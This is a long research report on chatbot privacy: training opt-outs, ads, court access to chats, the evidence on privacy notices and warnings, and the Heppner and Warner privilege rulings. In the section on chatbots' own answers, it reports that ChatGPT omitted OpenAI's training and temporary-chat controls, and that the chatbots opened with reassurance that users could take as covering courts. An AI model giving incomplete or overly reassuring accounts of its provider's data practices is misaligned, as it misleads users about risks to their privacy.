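Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless the user sent feedback or explicitly agreed. In August it announced that it would start training on them by default. Existing users had until 28 September to accept its new terms and privacy policy, and Anthropic asked them to choose whether to allow training as part of the same process.

The process included a switch labelled "Help Improve Claude", which was already on. If users accepted the terms without turning it off, Anthropic treated them as having agreed to training and to the longer retention. New users choose whether to allow training when they sign up, and anyone can change their choice later in the settings.

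Anthropic doesn't train on old chats that users leave alone, but if a user reopens one, it becomes a "resumed" session and the current training setting applies to it. A user who asks one more question in a two-year-old chat could make that chat available for training.

Christakis considers Claude's opt-out one of the more visible in his study, and it did show users the choice and let them refuse before training began. OpenAI's training setting is also on by default, but users have to find it themselves.

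Users' agreement is weak evidence of what they wanted, even if the request was easy to see. The process combined a required acceptance with an optional one, and counted leaving the switch on as a yes. People who wanted to get back to work had a reason to press the button quickly. Neither study reports how many turned the switch off, and even that number would be hard to interpret, because those who left it on would include both willing contributors and people who never saw it.

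### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States, for adults on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Christakis attributes the change partly to money, since OpenAI lost nearly $8 billion in 2025 and about 95% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid nothing.

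The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers and are labeled. OpenAI says that they don't influence the answers and that advertisers receive only overall figures on how their ads perform. So the main privacy question is how OpenAI itself uses chats to choose the ads.

OpenAI matches ads to the user's current conversation. If personalisation is on, as it is by default, the company may also use past chats, saved memories and earlier responses to ads. Users can turn personalisation off in the ad controls, clear the stored ad data, pay for a plan without ads, or choose a free option that has no ads but tighter usage limits. Temporary chats have no ads.

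OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive subjects, such as health, mental health and politics. But in February Christakis found no clear promise that OpenAI would leave sensitive information out of the profiles it uses to choose ads in other chats. Someone who discusses insomnia should see no ad beside that chat, but they couldn't tell from OpenAI's published rules whether that chat might affect the ads they see later when asking for a recipe.

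OpenAI's competitors have made a selling point of having no ads. Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign on this point, though it has written that it would be transparent about its reasons if it ever needed to "revisit this approach". In December 2025, the trade magazine Adweek reported that Google had told advertisers it would bring ads to Gemini in 2026. The following month, the head of Google DeepMind said there were no such plans. As of 26 October 2026, Google still said that it did not use Gemini chats to show ads and promised to communicate any change clearly.

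These statements describe current practice, and Altman changed his mind in less than two years. A chat that a user leaves in an account today could still be there when a company changes its advertising rules.

### Could a court obtain this chat?

A new user in Ohio might want to know what an AI product says about the privacy of chats before typing anything about a dispute with an employer. In the count of steps below, opening a document is one step and finding the relevant passage is another.

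OpenAI's help page on consumer data has a section on who may access content. One reason it lists for access is "to handle legal matters", which users could easily take to mean OpenAI's own lawsuits. The page also says OpenAI may keep deleted chats for legal reasons, and it links to the privacy policy, which has passages on subpoenas and on giving data to the authorities. Reaching those passages takes four steps and two documents. To learn that OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives chats to the police, the user needs two more steps and a third document, the company's law-enforcement policy.

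In Google's Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, the answer to "Who has access to my chats" lists reviewers and service providers but not courts. Further up the page, an entry on Google's legal bases under European and British data protection law states that Google processes Gemini data to comply with "legal process or enforceable governmental request". Reaching that entry takes three steps and one document, but someone in Ohio has little reason to open it. If they skip it, they have to search the general Google Privacy Policy, for a total of four steps and two documents.

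The wording is a bigger obstacle than the four steps, which are manageable for a determined person who knows what to look for. "Legal process" is a lawyer's term that includes subpoenas, but the only example Google gives in that entry is a request from a governmental authority. A person worried about an employer or a former spouse might conclude that the passage is about the police and doesn't apply to their situation.

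These texts mostly cover demands that the provider hand over chats. But an opponent in a lawsuit can get them from the user instead, as the tyre salesman's case showed. The court procedure that allows this applies to anything people write down, and few people would think to look for it in a chatbot's help pages.

### What the chatbots answer when asked

Users could also ask the chatbot. On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas he discussed with them would reach other people or appear in answers to similar questions. He asked each one once, in a new conversation, using the most advanced model available to him.

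Four of the five chatbots called the risk "very low" or "extremely low". DeepSeek called the matter complex and went straight to a list of risks, although Christakis says all five opened with reassurance. None ruled the risk out, and all five recommended precautions. ChatGPT suggested referring to a newly coined term as "Concept X". Grok and DeepSeek suggested running a model on the user's own computer for the most sensitive work, and DeepSeek also advised treating a chatbot as a "public-access tool".

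The precautions can be consistent with the reassurance, though Christakis argues that they contradict it. A doctor can call a side effect rare and still explain how to avoid it, and an academic with one valuable idea might sensibly guard against a small chance of losing it. The omissions in the answers are more troubling.

ChatGPT's answer offered seven practical suggestions, mostly about how to phrase the idea or prove who had it first, but did not mention the two controls OpenAI provides for this purpose, its training setting and temporary chats. Claude's answer was much better on this point. It gave the correct date of Anthropic's policy change, the default, both retention periods and where to find the switch. Grok's answer explained how to opt out but left out the exception for feedback. It also mentioned that a flawed sharing feature had exposed about 370,000 Grok conversations in 2025.

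One answer from each product is a small sample, and the same chatbot might answer differently if asked again. Newer models may also give better answers. Christakis rightly treats the answers as examples of what users hear, since chatbots can generate false statements about their own providers. He relies on published documents for what the companies do. A user who asks only the chatbot hasn't checked its answer against those documents.

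The question was about ideas leaking to other users, so the answers contained little about courts. Grok listed legal compliance among the reasons xAI might share chats, and DeepSeek pointed out that no attorney-client privilege applies. The other three did not raise the subject. Someone who asks whether a chatbot will pass on a secret and reads that the risk is "very low" could easily assume that this covers lawyers and police too.

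## Do notices, warnings and privacy settings change what users know or do?

Even if OpenAI put a sentence beside ChatGPT's text box explaining that courts can obtain chats, the worker with the payroll files might still type the same story. The sentence would make a difference only if the worker saw it, read it, understood it, remembered it when it mattered and acted on it. If 70% of the users who reached each step completed it, only about 17% would complete all five.

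No study seems to have followed the same chatbot users from reading a notice to understanding it and acting on it. Researchers have studied what chatbot users read and what they do when a warning interrupts them, but the best evidence on whether people understand a notice comes from studies of web browsers and police warnings.

### Seeing and reading

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study in which ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, such as summarising emails and finding a rule in a housing contract. The materials contained names, addresses and social security numbers. As in the real product, a menu behind the profile icon had switches for model training and memory. None of the students looked for either switch during the first session.

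In the second session, a panel with shortcuts to both switches appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information. Eight of the ten students noticed or explored the switches, and five used at least one. The switches did the same thing as before, so their location probably explains the earlier neglect more than the students' preferences do. Six of the students used ChatGPT daily and all were studying computing, so most people are unlikely to be better at finding a setting that nobody has pointed out.

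Few users seem to read the documents either. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 American chatbot users to rate their agreement with statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The average was 2.38 for reviewing a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of service, and 2.30 for feeling well informed about its privacy practices before starting to use it.

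The researchers recruited a convenience sample of easy-to-reach people through social media and acquaintances. About 61% of participants were under 35, and they were more educated than the country as a whole. They also reported their own habits, and people tend to exaggerate habits they think they ought to have. The true figure for reading is probably lower.

Skipping privacy policies is often reasonable. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 25 days a year.

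### The reassuring name of the privacy policy

Many people have taken the name "privacy policy" to mean that a website keeps their information private, even without opening the policy. The 2018 paper gathers six national surveys from 2003 to 2015, which asked in slightly different words whether a website with a privacy policy keeps users' information from other companies. In each survey, between 54% and 73% of the people who gave an answer wrongly thought so. Joseph Turow, who led most of the surveys, told Pew Research Center that many people "simply look at the label" and assume that the policy protects their privacy.

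This mistake has become less common. In 2022, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues asked 2,014 American adults about a similar statement, that a site with a privacy policy will not share their information with other companies without permission (*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, 2023). A third believed it, 44% correctly rejected it, and 23% didn't know. The claim that most Americans hold this belief is therefore out of date, although a majority were still wrong or unsure.

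The older percentages excluded people who were unsure. Excluding them from the 2022 survey too gives 43%, down from 63% in 2015. The change from telephone interviews to a mostly online survey could explain some of this drop, but a 20-point drop probably reflects some real learning.

The third who still believe that a privacy policy stops a company from sharing their data without permission have little reason to open one, because they think its existence already protects them. For them, a link labelled "privacy policy" could do more harm than no link. The question didn't cover court orders, so even people who answered correctly might not know that a court can order disclosure.

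In the 2022 survey, 37% of respondents wrongly thought that HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, stops apps that provide health information from selling users' data to marketers, and 45% didn't know. Many people therefore seem to share the mistake of the seven interviewees described earlier, who thought HIPAA covered their chatbot conversations.

### Understanding what a notice means

Temporary chats closely resemble private browsing, in which a web browser doesn't keep a history of the pages someone visits. This hides the visits from other people who use the same computer, but it does little to stop websites, employers or internet providers from recording them. Browsers usually explain some of this on the first page of a private window.

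*Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested these explanations on 460 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The researchers told participants about an invented browser called Onyx and showed each person one of 13 explanations, chosen at random. Twelve came from real browsers, with the brand name changed. The last was a deliberately vague control text that promised to protect users' privacy and keep them safe.

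Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, 14 of which had the same answer regardless of browser or circumstances. People who saw the vague text got an average of 10.4 of those 14 right, compared with 11.1 for those who saw the current explanation from desktop Google Chrome and 11.3 for those who saw the previous one. None of the other ten real explanations produced a statistically significant improvement.

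The researchers told everyone to read the explanation and let them reopen it during the quiz, so people probably scored higher than they would after seeing it in normal browser use. Even the best explanation raised the average score by less than one question.

Many of the participants' mistakes applied only to private mode. For someone logged in to a Google account, 1.5% thought Google would not link searches to that person in ordinary mode, but 56.3% thought so in private mode. The share who believed the government could not track someone's browsing was 4.1% for ordinary mode and 22.6% for private mode. Many participants confused the browser's history, which private mode does stop recording, with records that other companies keep.

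A person who starts a temporary or "incognito" chat could easily make the same mistake about the provider's copy of it. The experiment supports the worry that a product's name can create a false belief and that a few lines of text won't correct it. It doesn't measure how many chatbot users hold that belief. They may find it more obvious that a company receives their words, since the company's chatbot answers them.

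In the same study, Firefox's desktop explanation told users that the mode did not make them anonymous and that employers and internet providers could still know which pages they visited. The mobile explanation left this out, and people who saw it did significantly worse on questions about tracking by employers, internet providers and the government. The two texts differed in other ways too, but it seems likely that naming who can see the data helped. If so, a chatbot notice that mentions courts and opponents in lawsuits should work better than a request not to share "sensitive information".

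### The warning people already know by heart

American police must give suspects in custody a Miranda warning, named after a 1966 Supreme Court case, before questioning them. The warning includes the suspect's right to remain silent and the fact that anything they say can be used against them in court. A chatbot warning about courts would contain much the same message, but police give theirs in person, just before questioning, to someone with a strong reason to listen.

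Many people misunderstand the Miranda warning. The psychologist Richard Rogers gave a true-or-false survey to 149 defendants awaiting trial in Texas and Oklahoma jails and to 119 college students. According to *Miranda rights and wrongs*, 31% of the defendants and 36% of the students wrongly believed that prosecutors could use a suspect's silence as evidence. Many people also thought that the police could resume questioning a suspect who had asked for a lawyer and was waiting for one.

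Rogers told *Monitor on Psychology* (2011), the magazine of the American Psychological Association, that defendants often don't listen to the Miranda warning because they assume they already know their rights. American police forces use more than 800 versions of the warning, some readable by a seven-year-old and others requiring more than a college education. Palo Alto University's *Most Americans Do NOT have a Complete Understanding of their Miranda Rights* summarises later work by Rogers and colleagues. Even people who could recall the warning misunderstood what it meant, and only about 3% knew that their rights continued after questioning began.

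The research gives good reason to doubt that people understand a warning just because they can repeat it. A chatbot user could remember that courts can obtain chats but still think this applies only to criminals, or only to chats the user hasn't deleted.

This evidence gives less reason to think that a warning about courts would fail. About two-thirds of the people in Rogers's survey answered the question about silence correctly, and their mistakes were mostly about the finer details of their rights. A chatbot warning would need to get across a much simpler point, that the police can use your words against you. Suspects in custody are also frightened and under pressure to answer, whereas someone at home can take their time or close the app.

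### Remembering, and getting used to warnings

Memory is the step with the least evidence. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested the same kind of panel that the ten students used, and asked participants what they knew about protecting sensitive information in chats. Participants said they had become more cautious about what they submitted. But they had only just finished using the panel, and people who have guessed a study's purpose may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

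The students' behaviour is slightly better evidence. After meeting the panel at least once, four of the ten began to leave out some personal details before they pressed send. This shows that a warning can affect later messages within a session of about an hour, but not whether the students were still doing this a month later without the panel. One student had withheld some details early in the first session, before the panel existed, but stopped in later tasks, so caution may not last even an hour when someone is trying to finish their work.

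Repeating a warning might help people remember it, but it can also cause warning fatigue, in which people see a message so often that they stop paying attention to it. Wu and colleagues note that people often click through browser warnings, and that designers have tried to counter this by varying how the warnings look or choosing when they appear. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for privacy warnings in chatbots.

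The problem could be worse in a chatbot than in a browser, because most chats are harmless. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day for recipes and emails might dismiss a notice about courts 300 times before they want to discuss the payroll files, and by then they may no longer pay attention to it.

### Pointing to the risky words

Warnings seem to change behaviour when they point to particular words and offer an easy way to remove them. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' panel highlighted names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. With a click or two, students could replace these with a label or a made-up value, or shorten an address or date of birth to make it less exact.

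Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, one removed a few details, and one barely used the chatbot. When the panel appeared, three removed everything it flagged, five removed some of it, and two sent everything. The students mostly kept details they thought the chatbot needed for the task.

The panel was much less successful at getting students to look for risks themselves. The researchers had deliberately left some kinds of information unflagged, including health and financial details. Four students noticed such details, like a bank account number, or said there might be some, but did nothing about them. Only one searched for them. A warning that flags only some risks may lead people to assume everything else is safe.

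The study had ten students and no comparison group, so it can show how people react to the panel but can't reliably estimate its effect. The students always used the panel in the second session, and the personal details in the tasks were invented.

A larger, randomised experiment, *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), found a similar pattern. A chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, a topic that can involve admitting to something an employer would consider cheating. One group could not change the transcript afterwards. A second could edit it freely. The third could also edit it, with help from an AI model that underlined identifying details and offered to replace each one with a placeholder or something vaguer, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

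| | AI-flagged editing | Free editing | No editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Change in identifying details after editing | −41.2% | +2.6% | – |
| Participants who reduced their identifying details | 71.2% | 22.6% | – |
| Identifying details per message at the end | 0.107 | 0.259 | 0.247 |
| Average sense that editing improved privacy control (1–5) | 4.08 | 3.92 | – |

People who edited freely tended to correct typing errors or add to their answers, so identifying details increased slightly. Yet they felt about as much in control of their privacy as people the AI had helped, and the small difference in the last row is not statistically significant. Asking users whether a privacy tool makes them feel protected is therefore a poor way to test whether it works.

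The flagging helped least where participants had the most identifying details to remove. In the AI-assisted group, the quarter of participants with the fewest details (about 3.5 on average) removed 62% of them, while the quarter with the most (about 13) removed 36%. Editing didn't make the answers measurably less relevant, clear or specific, so people can often remove a name without making a conversation less useful.

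Li and colleagues let participants edit only after the interview, when the chatbot had already received everything. A consumer chatbot would have to show the warning before the user presses send, as in the students' panel. The experiment could not test whether interrupting people while they type would annoy them or make them give up.

Both tools also targeted identifying details, which matter much more if a stranger steals the chat than in a lawsuit. The worker could remove their name, the employer's name and every date from the payroll story. But the chat would still be in the worker's account, and the employer's lawyers would still read that the worker copied the files and wondered if it was a crime. To protect the worker, a tool would have to flag the admission, which is harder to recognise than a phone number and may be what the worker wants advice about.

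### Settings that reassure people, and settings that worry them

The presence of privacy settings can also affect what people disclose, even before they use them. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy and security control. They then surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant considered four of the controls, one at a time. For each, they imagined a chatbot with that control and rated how having it would change their willingness to confide in the chatbot and how protected they would feel.

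The researchers used odds ratios to compare the ratings for each control with those for deleting a conversation. An odds ratio below 1 means people tended to rate the control lower than deletion. For example, if half of participants rated deletion at or above some point on the scale, an odds ratio of 0.31 would mean about 24% rated the other control that high.

| Control | Willingness to confide | Feeling of protection |
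|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation (comparison) | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the account and all its data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Anonymous chat, not saved to the history | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Extra identity check at login | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Switch memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Opt out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Run the AI on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Deletion did best, while two technically stronger protections did badly. One of them, processing on the user's own device, could keep a conversation from the provider entirely, but many participants didn't understand it. One participant thought it meant continuing a chat on another device, and another thought it was about speed. Some who understood it expected it to make the chatbot less capable.

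The training opt-out ranked last for how protected it made participants feel. In written comments, some were confused about what training involved. The opt-out made others worry for the first time that a company might train on their most personal conversations by default. One wrote, "I fear my personal words will be used with other AI sessions". The opt-out didn't fully reassure them because they doubted it would work.

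The odds ratios show only that the opt-out helped less than deletion did. We can't tell from them whether people were less willing to use a chatbot with an opt-out than one without, though Kwesi and colleagues sometimes describe the result that way. The participants were also imagining a chatbot and predicting their own reactions, which may differ from what they would do in distress.

If the opt-out does frighten some people, that isn't necessarily a fault, because they learned something true about chatbots. A notice that never worried anyone would probably not be very informative. But the fear also gives companies a reason not to draw attention to the opt-out, since a company that mentions training prominently may lose users, while a rival that doesn't mention it keeps its own.

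About a third of participants (116) said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would let them speak more openly. But most of the UK users in Malki and colleagues' survey wrongly expected permanent deletion to be immediate. People who reveal more because they plan to delete it later may not be protected as soon as they expect.

Experiments from before chatbots support this concern. Turow, Hennessy and Draper cite work by Laura Brandimarte and colleagues, in which people who felt in control of how their information was released shared more of it and paid less attention to how others might misuse it, an effect sometimes called the control paradox. The interview experiment found no clear sign of this effect. People who could edit their transcripts were no more comfortable about sharing than people who couldn't. But the interview was fairly mild and done for research, and they might have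 answered differently if they had talked about an affair or a crime.

Another third of Kwesi and colleagues' participants (121) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 people both wanted to open up and doubted the protection. A few raised legal risks unprompted. One objected to the extra identity check because it would legally tie conversations to them, and another imagined a court scrutinising what they had written.

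About one in six thought that no control could meaningfully protect them. This resignation is also common outside chatbots. In the 2022 national survey, 46% of adults agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their personal data online. People who feel this way could read and understand a warning and still see no point in acting on it.

Few participants had used the less familiar settings. Of those who saw the training opt-out, 14% had used one in emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deletion. In Gumusel and colleagues' survey, 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a chat. The samples and questions differ, but the gap is a reason to distrust what people say they will do with settings.

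Changing privacy settings can also lead users to drop other precautions. One of the ten students switched off training and memory, and then stopped removing personal details from messages. The student reasoned that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise not to train on the messages. That may be right, but the promise covers only training, not human review or disclosure under a court order.

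### Could a reminder make people confide more?

New York and California require some chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, which lawmakers hoped would discourage people from becoming too attached. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the reminders might instead increase attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't mock them or gossip. Reminding them of this could encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener.

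They also warn that the reminder could hurt lonely people by telling them that the only thing that makes them feel supported is not a person.

Shi and colleagues' experiment supports the first step of the argument well, since expectations about judgment helped predict who chose the chatbot. But nobody in that experiment received a reminder. Most users already know that a chatbot isn't human, so a reminder might have no effect. The two researchers' prediction is plausible but still needs testing.

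A privacy warning would work differently, because it would tell users that people might read the conversation. That could make users more careful if they are opening up because they feel that no human is involved. But it could also go too far and silence someone in distress who has nobody else to tell.

### A trial of a warning about courts

We found no published trial of a warning that chats can be used in court. The closest experiments tested warnings about identifying details, and the closest analogies come from browsers and police interviews. Together they suggest that a short, specific, well-timed warning would probably work better than a privacy policy, but they don't provide a good estimate of how many people would change what they type.

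A convincing trial would recruit people who are in a real dispute, such as with an employer, a landlord or a former spouse, and who already use a chatbot. Researchers would randomly assign them to see one of four things whenever they began to discuss it:

- the usual reminder that the chatbot can make mistakes;
- a general request not to share sensitive information;
- a specific warning, such as "A court can order you or us to give this chat to the other side in a lawsuit";
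- the same warning with a suggestion for what to do, such as a link to free legal advice.

Studies of notices should mainly measure what people type, especially admissions of fault, statements about their motives and questions about hiding evidence. Counting only names and addresses would miss the messages that do the most damage in court.

Researchers should also quiz participants a few days later, mixing true and false statements about who can obtain a chat. If people in the third group had forgotten the warning, the provider would need to change the warning's wording or timing. If they remembered it accurately and typed the same things anyway, clearer wording would be unlikely to help. They might have decided the advice was worth the risk, or had nowhere else to get it. The fourth group would help distinguish between these explanations.

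The trial would need to be much larger than the chatbot studies so far. If 30% of people who see only the usual reminder type something an opponent could use, researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. They would need about 1,250 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 25%. The trial should also run for at least several weeks to show whether people begin to ignore the warning.

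The researchers would need to protect participants, because lawyers could demand any admissions the study collected. They could do this by analysing the chats on each participant's own device and receiving only the counts. At the end of the study, they should also tell all participants about the legal risk, including those who never saw the warning.

Finally, the trial should measure whether the warning keeps people from getting help. Some participants might give too little information to get good advice, or abandon the conversation without asking anyone else. A warning that halved the number of admissions but left many people with no help for an eviction would be hard to call a success. A provider could run such a trial far more easily than a university, since it controls what users see and could show each version to thousands of them in a day.

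## Does an unread privacy policy remove the expectation of confidentiality?

Few chatbot users read the privacy policy, but a judge can still hold them to it. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff concluded, partly from Anthropic's privacy policy, that a user of Claude could not reasonably expect confidentiality. This was apparently the first American ruling on whether someone under criminal investigation can keep their chats with a public chatbot from the government. Rakoff would have reached the same result without the policy, and several judges have since taken a more generous view of what users expect.

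American judges consider a person's expectations when deciding two separate questions. When someone claims attorney-client privilege, the judge asks whether they meant the conversation to stay confidential. When police obtain records without a valid warrant, the judge asks whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment. Heppner's case concerned only privilege, because the FBI had a warrant and his lawyers did not challenge it.

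### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings, a publicly traded financial company, of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on the charges he might face and how he could answer them. His lawyers had not asked him to do this.

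FBI agents searched his home in connection with his arrest that November and took documents and electronic devices. His lawyers then told the government that the material included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. They claimed privilege on the grounds that he had typed in things they had told him, had made the documents to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge decided. Rakoff ruled for the government at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and gave his written reasons a week later.

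In May, a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Heppner* (2025). The conviction doesn't show that the chats hurt him. Rakoff had suggested in February that the chats could be problematic if used at trial, according to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*. The court first set sentencing for 7 October, but Heppner had still not been sentenced on 22 October, as Kelly (2026) reported in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. He appears not to have appealed the privilege ruling by early December, which is unsurprising because a convicted defendant normally can't appeal until after sentencing.

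### Why Heppner would have lost anyway

Attorney-client privilege covers a communication between a client and a lawyer that they make to get or give legal advice and that they intend to keep, and do keep, confidential. A claim of privilege fails if any of these elements is missing.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner did not argue that it was. Rakoff wrote that this "alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege". The result would have been the same if Heppner had discussed his defence with a well-informed friend.

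Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. The defence said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". But since his lawyers had not directed him to use it, Rakoff considered only whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and pointed out that Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer. The disclaimer is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because people often ask chatbots legal questions despite being told this. Rakoff added that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant working for a lawyer sometimes does.

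Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not help, because a document that isn't already privileged doesn't become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer.

Heppner also claimed work product protection, and Anthropic's privacy policy played no part in Rakoff's ruling on that claim. Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had prepared the documents because he expected to be charged. But he held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own. The defence conceded that the documents later affected its strategy but did not reflect that strategy when Heppner wrote them.

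The defence cited a rule of criminal procedure that lets defendants withhold documents they made for their own defence when the government requests evidence before trial. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because agents had seized these documents under a search warrant. A defendant could therefore be entitled to refuse a request for a chat and still have it seized in a search.

Even if Anthropic had promised never to read, train on or disclose a word of Heppner's chats, he would have lost both claims.

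### What the privacy policy added

Rakoff nevertheless considered confidentiality, using the version of Anthropic's privacy policy dated 19 February 2025. Under that policy, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose personal data to third parties, including government regulators. It could also disclose data in connection with disputes or litigation without a subpoena. Rakoff wrote that the policy "clearly puts Claude's users on notice" of this. He said users had consented to the policy, but made no finding that Heppner had read it.

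Rakoff also supported the idea that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily give to a provider by citing Judge Stein's order that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. But Stein was deciding whether the newspapers' need for evidence outweighed the privacy of users who were not part of the lawsuit and whose names OpenAI would remove.

Rakoff relied partly on the use of chats for training, but his opinion does not discuss training opt-outs. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until September 2025. Heppner's lawyers said he made the documents that year, anticipating an indictment that came in late October. Depending on the month and his settings, Anthropic may not have been training on his chats.

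Opting out of training would have addressed only part of Rakoff's reasoning. A user who had opted out would have a somewhat better argument for confidentiality, but would still have to overcome the rest of the privacy policy, because the opt-out doesn't stop Anthropic from storing a chat or disclosing it in a lawsuit.

Confidentiality did affect the outcome on one point. Heppner's lawyers mentioned in passing that the documents included information they had given him. A lawyer's advice to a client is normally privileged from the start, so this information could be privileged even though Claude isn't a lawyer. Rakoff held in a footnote that Heppner had waived any privilege in the information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told anyone else.

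That footnote could affect many more people than the rest of the ruling. Someone who gets a confusing email from their divorce lawyer might paste it into a chatbot and ask what it means. By Rakoff's reasoning, they may have given up attorney-client privilege over what the lawyer told them.

### Would the same reasoning expose email?

The most detailed criticism is Curl and Kshirsagar's *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026). They agree that Heppner should have lost, but think Rakoff should have ended his analysis once he found that Claude was not a lawyer and that nobody had directed Heppner to use it.

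Their main objection is that his reasoning on confidentiality would also apply to ordinary cloud software. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology companies have terms similar to Anthropic's. If such terms destroy confidentiality, a client could lose privilege by drafting a letter to a lawyer in Google Docs. But lawyers routinely store privileged files with cloud companies, and this does not waive privilege if the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep the files confidential. New Jersey's highest court similarly held that an employee kept privilege in personal email opened on a work computer, despite the employer's policy on monitoring internet use. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* points out that even enterprise AI products may have similar disclosure terms, so business accounts might not avoid the problem either.

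Rakoff had partly anticipated the comparison, replying that using a cloud word processor isn't "intrinsically privileged" either. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that using one could destroy a privilege the document would otherwise have.

Curl and Kshirsagar also accuse him of inconsistency. They say he treats Claude as software when he explains why a user can't have a trusting professional relationship with it, but as a third party who hears secrets when he considers confidentiality.

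The ruling can reasonably be defended. Users accepted the terms and could have read them. Privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court, so judges interpret it narrowly and require the person claiming it to prove each element. Chatbot users also write to the provider's own system and want it to reply, whereas an email service carries a message to somebody else. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the Heppner ruling on the basis that AI takes part in a conversation. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) argues for treating AI platforms as tools, but the firm represented Heppner, so it is not a neutral source.

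The comparison with email is most persuasive against Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's right to disclose data. Any company that stores people's documents may have to obey a court order, so a clause about legal disclosure is weak evidence of whether a particular service is confidential. The comparison is weaker for training and human review, because a consumer chatbot provider may use the text for its own purposes. A lawyer is also supposed to investigate a cloud company before trusting it with a client's files, but nobody does this for a client who opens a free chatbot account.

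Curl and Kshirsagar worry most about clients with little money. A defendant who uses an AI translator to talk to their lawyer might lose attorney-client privilege because of terms they never read and could not negotiate, while one who can pay a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour keeps it.

Other judges don't have to follow Rakoff, just as he declined to follow an earlier decision from his own district. DLA Piper (2026) reads the ruling narrowly, as covering documents a non-lawyer made with a public tool that disclaimed any expectation of privacy. Even under that reading, the privacy policy is part of the rule, though Rakoff didn't need it to decide the case.

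### How *Warner* differs

On the day of Rakoff's hearing, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner reveal how she had used AI in her lawsuit against the company Gilbarco. Warner was representing herself. Gilbarco had demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case, arguing that she had waived work product protection by using ChatGPT.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti rejected the argument that using ChatGPT waives work product protection. Someone waives that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. Like Rakoff, he could have decided the matter without discussing what chatbots are, because Gilbarco had filed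 its request 18 days after the discovery deadline and he also found the information irrelevant.

McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) describes the two judges as reaching opposite conclusions on work product. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using a public AI tool waives work-product protection. Above the Law's *The Heppner And Warner Rulings* (2026) questions whether the rulings conflict.

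The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, and they do not conflict over waiver of work product protection. Rakoff held that Heppner had no such protection to waive, not that he had waived it by using Claude. Patti did not decide whether attorney-client privilege covered Warner's chats.

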